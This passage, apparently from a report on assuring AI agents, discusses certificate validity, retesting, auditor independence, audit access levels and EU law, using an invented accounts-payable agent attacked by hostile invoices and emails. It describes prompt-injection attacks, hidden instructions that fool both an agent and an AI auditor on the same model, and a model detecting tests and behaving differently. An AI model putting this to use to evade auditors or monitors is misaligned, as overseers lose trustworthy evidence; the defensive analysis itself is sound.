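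The vendor's claim allows 2 successes in 1,000 attempts by testers who may revise their attacks, but the success rate depends on what the testers do after they find an email that works. They could send it another 500 times and fail the agent, or stop at once and pass it. When testers adapt, it is more informative to report how many tasks they broke and how much effort the first success in each task took.

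A certificate should therefore describe the test and avoid the word "resists". For the accounts-payable agent, it might say (with invented figures):

Four testers and an automated attacker spent 60 working days trying to make release 4.2 queue a payment to an account they had chosen. They used the configuration in the annex, knew how its defences worked and could revise their attacks after each failure. All 6,000 attempts, across 20 payment tasks, failed. In 410 of them, the model requested the payment but the approved-account check blocked it. The agent also wrongly held 7 of 2,000 genuine invoices. These results cover only the attacks the testers tried, so another attacker might still succeed.

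The most useful result is that the model was fooled in 410 attempts, about 7% of the total. The headline score was perfect only because the account check prevented any loss of money. This gives a finance director a clear reason to keep that check switched on.

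## How long a test result or certificate stays valid

Suppose testers try for 60 days to break release 4.2 of the accounts-payable agent and fail, and a week later the vendor switches the agent to a newer model. The product's name, screens and price stay the same, so the finance director has no reason to suspect that the test report describes a different agent. This could easily happen between two quarterly tests. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September and announced its successor in November.

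### What can change under a certificate

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of what a bank's agent may do and what evidence supports it. Each record applies only to one configuration of the agent, including its credentials, and to the period when that configuration was in force. If the configuration changes, the old evidence may no longer apply. The paper warns that an agent can come to exceed its limits "without any explicit institutional decision".

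Some changes happen without anyone editing the agent. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how to validate agents, lists drift in memory or retrieved text, new versions of tools and data formats, and shifts in the environment or workload. The accounts-payable agent might save a note in March that a supplier's new bank details are "confirmed", and rely on it in June. Attackers also develop new methods, which can make an old result misleading even if the agent stays the same.

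The vendor's three claims don't all depend on the same parts of the agent:

| Change | "Resists prompt injection" | "Cannot pay an unapproved account" | "Logs every action" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Void until retested | Stands if the payment service enforces it | Check that the log captures the new model's tool calls |
| New standing instructions | Retest | Stands | Stands |
| New tool that edits supplier records | Void until retested | Void if the tool can change the approved list | Void until the log covers the tool |
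| Months of accumulated memory | Retest with the memory in place | Stands | Stands |
| Wider permissions | Retest the affected tasks | Void if the agent can now approve accounts | Void if the agent can now delete entries |
| Newly published attack emails | Retest with them | Stands | Stands |

The claim about prompt injection goes out of date fastest because it depends on the model's judgement, but one careless permissions change can defeat the account check. A certificate that covers all three claims should therefore list what would void each one.

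Evidence can also stop applying when the agent hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a trading agent whose model, instructions, tools and credentials stay fixed while the market enters a state that nobody had evaluated. The old evidence is still valid for ordinary markets, but it doesn't support a claim that the agent trades safely in the new state, so the system reduces what the agent may do. Similarly, if the accounts-payable company buys a Polish subsidiary, a test that used only English invoices is weak evidence of how the agent will handle Polish ones.

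### How certificates aged for older products

Nobody has comparable data on certified agents yet, but *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) is a large study of conventional security products. It covers the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Its software also collects FIPS 140 certificates, but its vulnerability figures cover only Common Criteria.

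The researchers compared the certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly known flaws and the products they affect. Their program recorded a match if the vendor was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers then checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of them correct.

The program found 3,114 known vulnerabilities across 362 certified products. About 59% became public after the product was certified and 41% before. These figures exclude smartcards because that industry seldom reports flaws to the database.

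The 59% figure doesn't measure how often evaluators missed flaws. A flaw that became public in the third year may have been there during the evaluation, or a later update may have introduced it. It may also be in a part of the product that the evaluation excluded, because the matching doesn't check for this. The split also depends on how long a product was in use before and after certification. If its flaws became public at a steady rate for four years before certification and six years after, 60% would appear afterwards even if the evaluation had no effect. Without a comparison group of uncertified products, the study can't show whether certification reduced the number of flaws.

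The 41% raises the separate question of why products with publicly known flaws received certificates. Some products probably contained patches that the certificates didn't mention, and some of the matches between flaws and products were wrong. But one vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when its certificate was issued.

In the same study, products that faced a more demanding vulnerability assessment tended to have less severe flaws (a correlation of −0.34), but hardly fewer of them (−0.08). This doesn't prove that the evaluations helped, because careful vendors may choose harder evaluations.

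The study does show that a buyer who relied on the certificate alone would have missed most of the flaws that eventually came out. Finding a vulnerability also seems rarely to end a certificate early. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, and only two of those products had a listed vulnerability. Vendors probably ended most of the 43 early for other reasons, which the public records don't give.

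A flaw in a shared component can undermine many certificates. The program linked the ROCA flaw directly to 16 certificates, then found another 119 that referred to those 16. In June 2017, an EU-wide memo warned governments about ROCA but listed other products, and Estonia didn't realise that its identity cards contained the same faulty code. Many certified agents may likewise run on one company's model. If their certificates name the model and its version, buyers can work out whether a newly discovered weakness affects those agents.

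### Expiry dates, retests and suspension

The simplest remedy is an expiry date or a regular retest. AIUC-1 uses both, with a 12-month certificate and quarterly attack tests. Neither depends on the vendor to report changes, and a retest can include attacks that didn't exist at the time of the previous one.

Suppose the vendor makes changes at random times, once a month on average. If it makes an average of *n* changes between tests, the latest result describes the agent actually in use for this share of the time:

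(1 − e^(−n)) / n

With annual tests, *n* is 12 and the share is 8%, while quarterly tests reduce *n* to 3 and raise the share to 32%. If only one change in four affects the claim, the quarterly figure rises to 70%. Reaching 70% without identifying which changes affect the claim would take a full test about every three weeks.

There is a strong argument for retesting after defined changes. Hsu and colleagues propose sorting changes into those that void the evidence, those that require a partial retest and those that have no effect. Their record would also expire on a fixed date if no change voids it sooner. To do this, the vendor needs to know what each claim depends on. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) recommends mapping the agent's models, prompts, tools, permissions and other dependencies, and running checks on a schedule and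 after relevant changes.

Vendors have an incentive to call every change minor. DO-330, an aviation standard for the tools used to develop aircraft software, has a rule that addresses this. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a tool needs requalification if a change affects how its output relates to the certification objectives, and an applicant who claims a change has no such effect has to prove it. Under this rule, the vendor of an accounts-payable agent couldn't keep its certificate after a model update just by calling the update routine.

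The time testing takes limits how often anyone can retest. According to slides from Cisco (2025), attacking one model by hand takes 7 to 15 weeks, and testers should repeat the work whenever the model changes. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a reason to make manual testing look slow. But even if testing took seven weeks, a vendor that changed its agent monthly would release a new version before testers finished with the last one. It would have to use automated tests for most changes and reserve manual testing for important ones, such as a new model or a tool that can move money.

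Continuous monitoring can reveal a change within minutes, but somebody has to decide in advance what should happen when it does. *Beyond Component Testing* argues that without explicit expiry conditions, monitoring can only show that something changed. For example, a dashboard might show that the agent's model changed on 3 May but still mark its certificate as valid.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) goes further and proposes changing what a certificate means under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The certificate would state that a product was under "continuous, capability-current defence", with an AI agent repeatedly attacking it and supplying fixes, rather than that it had no known exploitable vulnerabilities on one date. The new statement would stay true for longer, but mainly because it is a weaker claim. An accounts-payable agent could be enrolled in such a programme and still pay a fraudster.

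Suspension helps enforce the other remedies, and it can restrict an agent without switching it off. In the trading example, replacing the model automatically reduces the agent's authority until new evidence supports the old limits. After a model update, the accounts-payable agent could keep matching invoices while an employee approves every payment.

Mistaken suspensions would hurt honest vendors and their customers. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economics paper on when platforms may refuse certified agents, would put a time limit on emergency suspensions and require logged technical reasons. Where the risk is disputed or fixable, it would also give the agent's side notice, a chance to fix the problem, an appeal and a route to recertification. For payments, the certifier should probably suspend first and hear the appeal afterwards, because advance notice would give a fraudster more time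 to act.

### Cisco's proposal for continuous outside testing

*The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026) proposes continuous independent assurance for security products. An outside evaluator would test how well a product works in an environment like a customer's, whether the vendor's fixes work, and how quickly the defences respond to an attack and contain it. The tests would adapt over time and produce repeatable evidence. Liles says researchers still need to establish what works and what it would cost to sustain.

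For the accounts-payable agent, a laboratory could keep a permanent copy of a typical customer's set-up and receive every release. If the agent paid a hostile invoice, the vendor would send a fix, and the laboratory would retest the agent with the same invoice and 20 rewordings of it. If the agent blocked the original but paid on several of the rewordings, the fix would be too specific to the original invoice. The laboratory could also measure how long the vendor took to notice each bad payment and stop the next one.

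Liles works at Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which sells firewalls, email filters and other security products. In the Cisco Talos interview *Ryan Liles master of technical diplomacy*, Liles says the job is to get Cisco's products tested externally, because nobody will take the company's word for their quality. Cisco would gain if buyers came to expect constant testing that smaller rivals couldn't afford. But it would also risk having its own failures recorded more often, so the proposal isn't purely self-serving.

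The rise in disclosed vulnerabilities supports more frequent testing. Talos counted 1,415 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's October 2026 release, compared with about 100 a month before June. These are flaws in ordinary software, and the higher count may partly reflect better searching. But when an agent runs on such software, far more flaws are now disclosed while an annual certificate is still valid.

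### Whether the vendor ends up supplying the evidence

One objection to continuous assurance is that it replaces an outsider's occasional inspection with the vendor's own monitoring. For example, under *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from the European standards body ETSI, the provider of an AI system defines the scope, turns the requirements into measurements, runs the measuring software and supplies the results. An outside auditor can review the scope and judge the evidence. In the most automated version, which ETSI calls a "living certificate", the certifier's software reads the results as they arrive and can renew or revoke the certificate by itself.

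If the accounts-payable vendor's monitor didn't count payments that go through an older version of the payment service, the certifier's software would receive perfect results every day and keep renewing the certificate. An inspector who visited once a year might ask about the older version.

The objection is largely right about ETSI's design, though the design includes some safeguards. The people who rely on the assessment approve the measurement plan at the start and after significant changes, and the certifier is responsible for judging the evidence impartially. But the provider remains responsible for the integrity of the evidence, and the certifier doesn't have to take its own measurements.

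This problem doesn't apply to every form of continuous assurance. The assessor could open an ordinary customer account, send hostile invoices at times the vendor can't predict, and use its own bank account to receive any payments. Bank statements and tamper-evident logs would provide further checks on the vendor's records. Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank using an agent test it in the bank's own environment, and that a qualified independent assessor then run the same tests for the highest level of assurance. The vendor's monitoring would still be useful for reporting changes quickly, but outsiders would decide whether the claim still held after a change.

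### How to read a certificate

In Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, whose team built sec-certs, suggests what a buyer should look for first in a Common Criteria or FIPS 140 document. The list includes the exact product and version, the assurance level, the evaluated configuration and whatever the document declares out of scope. For an AI agent, the entries might look like this:

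| What to read | A useful entry | A reason to ask more |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2, with the model and its version | Only the product's name |
| Configuration | Email, order and payment tools on, with human approval above $5,000 | "Standard settings" |
| Date | When the attack tests ended, when the certificate expires and which changes void it | Only the date of issue |
| Exclusions | "We did not test changes to the approved-account list" | No exclusions listed |
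| Current status | Active today in the issuer's own register | A badge on the vendor's website |

A certification can have surprising exclusions. Janovsky and colleagues cite a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed the local network was trusted. The certification report stated that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to that network. A buyer planning to put the camera on an ordinary office network needed to know about this assumption.

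Bakhtina points out that a certificate's PDF looks the same after the certificate lapses, so it can't show whether the certificate is still valid. CRoCS (2026), the Masaryk research group behind sec-certs, counted more than 5,000 FIPS 140 certificates and found that 950 to 1,000 were active, which means about four in five were inactive. The sec-certs website lets buyers look up certificates under both schemes and subscribe to changes. Janovsky and colleagues would also like issuers to publish the reason whenever a certificate ends and to offer an automatic status check, like the one for websites' security certificates.

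Even an active certificate may describe a release the vendor no longer runs. The finance director should ask which release and model are handling the company's invoices today and compare them with the certificate. The contract could also require ten days' notice before the vendor changes the model, tools or permissions, so the company has time to switch on manual approval until new test results arrive.

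## How independent the assessor must be, and how much access is enough

Even an up-to-date certificate is weak evidence if the assessor had a reason to go easy on the vendor. Suppose an audit firm charges the accounts-payable vendor $40,000 a year and expects to keep the work for five years. If the firm fails the agent and the vendor moves to another auditor, the firm loses $200,000 in fees. If it passes an agent with a security flaw, it may lose nothing, because few customers will learn that a better test would have found the flaw.

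The finance director should therefore ask who chose the assessor, who pays it and who can replace it. For a SOC 2 report or a Common Criteria evaluation, the answer to all three is normally the vendor.

### Vendor-paid audits and the alternatives

Vendor-paid audits have practical advantages. The vendor gains from a good report, so it is willing to pay, while each of its 200 customers would rather another customer paid. A vendor that has paid for an audit also has a reason to cooperate with it. If vendors couldn't pay, there would probably be far fewer audits, at least at first.

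The case against them appears in Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by more than 40 researchers for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may end up "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't solve this, because the auditor may still expect a harsh report to cost it future work or future access. (Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI, and two work for AIUC, so they have an interest in more auditing.)

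Some safeguards work even if the vendor pays the auditor. The proposal would stop audit firms from depending on one client for much of their revenue, keep auditing separate from consulting, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies. In other fields, the usual limit on revenue from one client is 10% or 15%. The $40,000 contract above would put a small firm that earns $250,000 a year over both limits.

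Brundage and colleagues also list other sources of money, each with its own likely problems:

| Who pays | Why it could help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate the risk | They can insure a weak agent at a higher price |
| A fund that a regulator runs | A vendor can't reward a lenient auditor | Somebody has to create the fund and choose auditors well |
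| Business customers in high-stakes sectors | They bear the losses | Each may wait for the others to pay |
| A levy on the whole industry | No single vendor controls the fee | Vendors may together control the body that spends it |

The researchers don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The best evidence comes from outside AI. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the economists assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories cut their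 pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much it mattered who paid the auditors. But it suggests a modest reform for agent certification. Vendors could keep paying a fixed fee, while the scheme repeated some of the tests and chose each auditor by lot, so that lenient auditors would gain no extra business.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor with no financial ties to the vendor may still have too little access to reach a firm conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the levels for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but the same distinctions apply to smaller vendors.

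AAL-1, or limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditors query several versions of it, switch off some of its filters and read a limited set of internal documents. For everything else, they rely largely on what the company tells them. They might discover that a malicious invoice can make the agent redirect a payment, but they would probably not learn that the vendor runs a riskier version of the agent for its largest customers. The proposal uses the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion about the whole that auditors draw from correct findings about the part they examined.

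AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments and check that customers receive the model the auditors tested. At the accounts-payable vendor, they might find that managers skipped the required security review before a rushed release. They could still miss problems outside their sample, or fraud the company had carefully hidden.

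An audit at AAL-3, or high assurance, lasts for years. The auditors can examine any system, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and watch major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. An audit at this level should expose most concealment, such as an undisclosed second version of the payment service, unless the company has tampered with the monitoring.

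At AAL-4, or very high assurance, assessors assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers check one another's findings, inspect buildings without notice and test the hardware for tampering. This level is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, so it is far more than an invoice-matching product needs.

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January, they recommended AAL-1 for all developers of the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

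Few accounts-payable vendors could afford even AAL-1 at that price. They wouldn't need much of the work, though, such as testing whether the agent can help build biological weapons. Vendors could adopt the most useful part of the scheme cheaply by having auditors specify in each report what they checked themselves and what they took on trust.

### What each kind of access reveals

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access that an auditor might have. They took the first three from software testing and added the fourth:

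| Access | What the assessor can do | What it could reveal about the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and observe the results | A particular email redirects a payment |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as how likely the model was to choose each word | The model came close to obeying an email that failed |
| White-box | Examine the weights and internal activity, and retrain the model | A computer search of the model's internals finds an attack that people would not think of |
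| Outside-the-box | Read source code, documents, training data and the results of internal tests | The agent's login can edit the approved-account list, or the vendor already knew of a successful attack |

White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an assessor could have the source code and internal test results without the model's weights.

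Casper and colleagues argue that an assessor who can only query a system must guess at some of its behavior, because nobody can try every input. Queries also don't show which part of a system stopped an attack. In the earlier example of a test report, a black-box assessor would see 6,000 failed attacks and might never learn that the approved-account check had stopped 410 of them.

White-box access also allows stronger attacks. With the weights, a program can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use the results to search efficiently for an attack. The advantage is clearest for systems that process images. For language models, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive and that some of the best attacks come from people, as in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran.

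*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit because it gives evidence about the actual system. A vendor's documents may describe an approval step that an engineer switched off last month, but a test payment will show whether the step works. The paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, since a model may detect a test and behave differently. Its main argument is still compatible with Casper and colleagues' position. An assessor should always test the running product, and usually needs further access as well.

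Most accounts-payable vendors rent their model from a larger company, so they can't give an assessor the weights. But the finance director mainly needs to know whether an attacker can get money out, and the assessor can probably learn more about that from the payment service's code, the permissions and the logs than from the weights.

An assessor also needs two accounts. One should have special privileges, such as high usage limits and the ability to switch off filters. The other should look like an ordinary customer's, because the vendor might exclude known testers' accounts from its fraud monitoring.

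In practice, assessors often get much less than this. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testers of the leading models usually have a few weeks at most, and sometimes days. Some have had very low usage limits, or have had the company update the model halfway through the test. A report should describe the access the assessor had, because finding no successful attacks after three days of queries is weaker evidence of security than finding none after three months with the source code.

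### Protecting the vendor's secrets

Vendors have good reasons to limit access. Source code contains trade secrets, accounts-payable logs contain suppliers' bank details, and a leaked description of the agent's defences would help fraudsters.

Casper and colleagues suggest that a vendor could let assessors examine sensitive material by keeping it on its own servers and running the assessor's programs there. The assessor can prepare those programs using a mock version of the system with invented data. This still needs care, because some outputs could let an assessor reconstruct a model without seeing its weights.

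Alternatively, the assessor can work in a secure room at the vendor's office, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts can add penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could make assessors no more likely to leak secrets than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. That seems plausible for a few assessors under strict contracts, but each additional one gives thieves another target.

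The assessor also needs to keep its test material secret. If the vendor can watch the test on its own servers, it can block the particular emails used in the test without fixing the underlying weakness. The secure enclaves described earlier could hide each side's material from the other. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried this kind of arrangement, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

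A confidentiality agreement shouldn't cover the result, or buyers may never see it, as in the chip-and-PIN case. The contract should let the agent's assessor publish the scope, the access and the conclusion, even if the agent fails. If the vendor refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, if the vendor won't show who can edit the supplier list, the assessor shouldn't conclude that the list is safe.

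### Assessors that share the agent's blind spots

An assessor with good access and no financial ties can still miss a fault if it relies on the same AI model as the agent it is testing. This matters more as assessors use AI agents to read logs, repeat checks and write attacks. A hidden instruction that fools the accounts-payable agent may also fool an auditing agent that runs on the same model.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit's independence on three scales. Their scale for evidence, described earlier, runs from the agent's own account to records made in attested hardware. The scales for the assessor's *principal* (whoever controls it) and *substrate* (the technical components it runs on) are:

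| Grade | Principal independence | Substrate independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The assessor uses the same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting as the agent |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation does the audit | The model version differs, but the two share tools, filters or hosting |
| 2 | The organisation under audit hires and pays an outside firm | The model family, its maker and the tools differ, though the two may share a cloud provider |
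| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the assessor, which has enforceable access | The two share no learned component, and the assessor gets its data by a separate route |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. If the vendor or the assessor won't disclose which model it uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. An AI system may gather evidence at any grade, but a named person has to issue the opinion.

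Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula to show why shared components matter. If the agent misses a fault with probability pA and the assessor misses it with probability pB, then

P(both miss) = pA pB + ρ √(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), 1% of faults get past both. If ρ is 0.44, about 5% do. If ρ is 1, 10% do, and the assessor finds no faults that the other missed.

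Adding more AI assessors helps less than one might expect. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine AI judges from seven model families labelled about 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Random errors partly cancel out when many judges vote, but shared errors don't. A group of *n* judges with correlation ρ is therefore only as reliable, in the sense of how much its average vote varies, as this number of independent judges:

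n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Ghanem and Al-Bander round the result to two judges and calculate a correlation of about 0.44 from that. With that correlation, even 1,000 judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were unrelated, fewer than one such item would be expected. The answer key may have been wrong on some of those items, which would make the judges look more alike than they are. The judges were labelling text rather than auditing agents, so the correlation may differ in an audit. But the result is a good reason not to treat agreement among several AI reviewers as separate confirmations.

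A simple program that compares each payment with the approved-account list can help more than another AI model, because hidden text can't change how it makes the comparison. It should read the bank's records directly, because if it gets its data through the agent's own connection, it will have any gaps in that data too.

### The internal audit that surfaces 5.9% of missed faults

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their model to an agent much like the one in the running example, which matches invoices to orders and flags exceptions. In their internal audit, the company's audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to recheck the work, using logs that the provider controls. They assume that:

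- each agent misses 10% of faults
- 90% of the second agent's misses have a common cause, meaning that something the agents share makes both of them miss the fault
- the internal team reports 60% of what the second agent catches

Out of 10,000 faults, the first agent would miss 1,000. The second agent would miss 900 of these because of the components it shares with the first. It would catch about 99 of the other 100, which don't involve those components. The team would report 60% of those 99, so the audit would reveal about 59 faults, or 5.9% of those the first agent missed.

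The outside firm in this comparison uses a different company's model, a rule-based checker and attested records. Its assumed common-cause share is only 5%, and it reports 90% of what it catches. It would miss 50 of the 1,000 faults for shared reasons and about 91 of the other 950. It would catch the remaining 859 and report 773 of those, which is 77.3% of all 1,000 faults.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from parameters they set, not from measurements of real audits. They took the 5% from an industrial safety standard's range for electronic equipment, and chose the 90% and 60% themselves. With other values they consider plausible, the internal audit's figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. If the rule-based checker doesn't reduce the correlation between the AI models, the outside audit's figure falls to 45.8%.

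The figures also depend on the type of fault. The 5.9% applies to hidden instructions that suppress a warning and to duplicate invoices with a changed payee. In the model, the internal audit has no chance of detecting an operator who rewrites the logs, or two agents that secretly cooperate, because the provider's logs aren't tamper-evident. This is too pessimistic for payments, since the team could compare a rewritten log with a bank statement. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves.

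Still, the model shows that hiring an outsider may achieve little if the outsider uses the same AI as the agent, because both can miss the same faults. An outside firm using the agent's model family and tamper-evident records would surface 8.9% of the hidden-instruction faults. An internal team using a different model, a rule-based checker and attested records would surface 51.6%. The internal team would have to suppress about 90% of its findings before the outside firm did better, though a vendor under pressure to win a large customer might do that.

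More copies of the same AI model wouldn't solve the problem either. In this statistical model, 900 of the 1,000 missed faults would escape any number of same-family agents. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, pointed out that this hard limit is partly an assumption. Correlations between pairs of reviewers can't show whether some faults defeat every reviewer or are merely difficult for most of them. To find out, researchers would have to plant known faults and test panels of at least three reviewers.

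### Whether the weakest link should set the grade

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest grade because a single failure can ruin an audit. A corrupt assessor can approve anything, an assessor with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and a false record can mislead an honest expert.

A test of this rule covered all 64 possible combinations of grades. For each combination, it compared the overall grade with the audit's chance of surfacing the type of fault it was worst at finding, with both put on a common scale. Using the lowest grade as the overall grade overstated the audit's value in 26.6% of combinations, while using the average overstated it in 92.2%. Excellent scores on two scales can keep the average high despite a zero on the third.

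But multiplying the grades overstated the value in only 15.6% of combinations, and it ranked the audits slightly better. This isn't surprising, because the underlying model also multiplies its factors. Multiplying understated the value more often, in 34.4% of combinations compared with 23.4% when using the lowest grade.

Using the lowest grade as the overall grade can also rank two audits in the wrong order. In the model, an internal team that scores 1 for who pays it and 3 on the other two scales gets an overall grade of 1, yet surfaces at least 51.6% of missed faults of every type. An audit that scores 2 on all three scales gets an overall grade of 2 but surfaces as few as 45.8%. A 2 for who pays the assessor is not necessarily worth the same as a 2 for which model the assessor uses.

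The weakest-link argument is therefore sound for severe weaknesses but poor for small differences. A buyer should reject an audit that rests entirely on the agent's own account, however independent the auditor is. To choose between two reasonable audits, the buyer needs to see all three grades, which Ghanem and Al-Bander also want audit reports to publish.

### Whether the assessor is competent

None of this helps if the assessor doesn't know how to attack an agent. CREST, a non-profit industry body, accredits companies that do *penetration testing* (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems). In July 2026, it opened an accreditation for "AI-Enabled Penetration Testing", which covers how a testing company uses AI in its own work, including how people supervise it. Buyers could easily misread the name, but Simpson (2026) explained in CREST's announcement that the accreditation doesn't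 cover whether the company can test AI systems.

CREST's accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing is an optional addition to its ordinary penetration testing accreditation. Poireault (2026), in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, reports that CREST can enforce it through its existing complaints and disciplinary process. Ten companies held it by 3 September, according to Poireault's later article, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026).

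A buyer of the accounts-payable agent should look instead for CREST's separate accreditation, "Security Testing of AI", which opened in August. CREST assesses the testing company's expertise, its methods and the evidence behind its conclusions. The standard covers the whole system, including the model, memory, tools and any other systems the AI's output affects (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). For this agent, that would include the payment service. The first four companies to qualify, named in November, were Capture The Bug, Cyberis Reply, CyberLab and Swarmnetics (Salivio, 2026, *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*).

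Buyers won't have much choice for a while because so few companies are qualified. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has announced a similar scheme and planned to launch it by the third quarter of 2026 (EDB, 2026, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*).

CREST's programme also began without requirements for using AI in incident response or in threat-led penetration testing, which imitates the methods of real attackers. In July, CREST listed both sets of requirements as still to come. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports CREST's finding that 81% of threat-led testing providers already use AI beyond experiments, although they limit its autonomy.

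Neither accreditation is a finding about a particular agent or changes who pays the tester or how much access the vendor allows. A company with both accreditations could still spend two days sending emails to the accounts-payable agent and find nothing. The finance director should ask who did the testing, how long they spent and which AI model their tools used. If the tools used the same model as the agent, somebody should repeat the most important checks with a different model or a simple program.

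## Whether outside assessment should be required by law

The accounts-payable vendor can choose whether to have its agent assessed, but a law could require it. Governments have begun to write rules about outside audits of AI, though most of these rules apply to companies that train *frontier models*, the most capable AI models, rather than to the products that other companies build on them.

An audit of a frontier developer might examine how well the developer contains its models during training and whether it fixes the problems its staff report. The accounts-payable vendor rents a model from such a developer, so the vendor's customers benefit a little if the developer is careful. But the audit wouldn't show whether the vendor's payment service checks each account against the approved list. Only an assessment of the product can show that, and even EU law seldom requires an outsider to do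 one.

### When the AI Act requires an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act reserves its main security duties for *high-risk* systems. Some qualify because of how people use them, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Others qualify because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that already need third-party assessment under other EU laws.

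The provider of a high-risk system (usually the vendor) must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. It can do this alone for some systems, but others require a *notified body*, an assessor that a national authority has approved. The European Commission's *Article 43* reproduces and summarizes the rule. The dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July.

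| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometrics | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | Whoever must assess the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |

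Under the self-assessment procedure in *Annex VI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider checks its own management system, technical documentation and development process. ISO/IEC calls this kind of assessment first-party. National authorities can investigate later, but no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale.

When the Act does require a notified body, the provider can normally choose which one, so it still has an incentive to pick a lenient assessor. The main exception is biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, which a public authority assesses. The July amendment also clarified that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't by itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside assessor. The manufacturer can still self-assess if the product's own law allows this under official standards and the manufacturer also applies standards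 covering the AI requirements.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count. The rule resembles the earlier proposals for retesting after defined changes, but in most cases the provider would repeat its own assessment.

### Logging, cybersecurity and the late standards

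Two of the Act's requirements correspond to the vendor's claims about its agent. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to trace how they worked. It doesn't require the records to be tamper-evident (see the section on logs).

Article 15 requires a system to maintain "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its life. The fuller text in *Article 15*, on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists attacks that a provider may need to address, including corrupted training data, attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to make a model err. The list doesn't name prompt injection, though it probably counts as the last of these. The article also doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of attempts.

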